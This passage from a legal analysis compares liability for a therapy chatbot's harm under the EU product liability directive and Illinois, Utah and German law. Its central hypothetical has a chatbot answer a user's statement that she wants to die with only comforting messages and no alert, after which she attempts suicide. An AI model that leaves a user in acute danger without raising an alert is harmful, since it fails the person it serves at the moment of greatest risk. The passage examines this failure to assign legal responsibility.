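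The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its recitals describe this as medically certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require therapy or medical treatment. Depression or psychosis would qualify if a doctor confirmed it. Dependence on a chatbot is less certain to qualify, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases has an entry for gaming disorder but none for chatbot dependence. A claimant would have a stronger case if she proved that her dependence caused or worsened an illness.

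Companies will probably argue that harmful advice is information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could compare the chatbot's replies to that column. The comparison is weak because a chatbot's design determines how it answers each person, but courts haven't yet ruled on this argument.

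The directive also does not reduce a maker's liability to the injured person when a third party, such as a therapist who missed an alert, contributed to the harm. The maker can seek a share of the compensation from the therapist afterwards, but the injured person doesn't have to wait for them to settle that dispute.

### One injured user in Illinois, Utah and Germany

Suppose a psychologist's clinic gives version C to a woman who begins opening it every night and stops calling her sister. After four months, she tells the chatbot that she wants to die. It responds with comforting messages but sends no alert. She attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. The usage log recorded every visit, but the psychologist never opened the log.

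If the psychologist is fined for breaking Illinois's ban on therapeutic communication by AI, the money goes to the state, not to the woman. She would sue the psychologist and the clinic for malpractice, and the developer for negligence and a defective design. Illinois courts treat the breach of a safety statute as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut, so the ban makes her case against the psychologist easier.

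Illinois also lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any defendant who bears at least 25% of the fault, and that threshold doesn't apply in medical malpractice cases. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the psychologist and the clinic could have to pay its share too. Their insurers would probably pay if they accepted the claim. If the insurers refused because the psychologist had broken the law, the woman might have to collect from the clinic's own assets.

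Offering the chatbot doesn't by itself break Utah law, so the woman would have to show that a competent psychologist would have checked the log or arranged for alerts. The state caps malpractice damages for pain and suffering at $450,000. Her claim against the developer might be stronger, especially if the company had filed a policy that promised to respond to acute danger. Each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so if a jury assigned 60% to a developer with no money or insurance, she couldn't collect that 60% of her damages.

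In Germany, her public health insurer would pay for her treatment first and could then recover the cost from whoever was liable. If the developer released the app after December 9, 2026 and German law had implemented the directive, she could claim from the developer without proving carelessness. She could also sue the psychologist under the Civil Code. She would normally have to prove that an error caused her injury, but if the error was gross, the psychologist would have to prove that it didn't. Ignoring months of nightly use might be an ordinary error, while ignoring an alert about suicide would much more likely be a gross one.

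A claimant in Germany is also more likely than one in the United States to find a defendant who can pay. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires device makers to have enough financial cover for product liability claims, in proportion to the product's risk and the company's size. German courts usually award less for pain and suffering than American juries do, so a successful claim in Germany might still bring less money.

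If she never attempts suicide but uses the app every night, can't stop, and loses touch with her sister, she would probably need a diagnosed illness to claim for the harm to her health in Germany. In Utah she would have trouble proving both an injury and its cause. Illinois is slightly more favourable, because *Corgan* also allowed a patient to recover for emotional distress without a physical injury when a psychologist was at fault. But that psychologist had sex with his patient in the guise of therapy, which is very different from failing to read a usage log.
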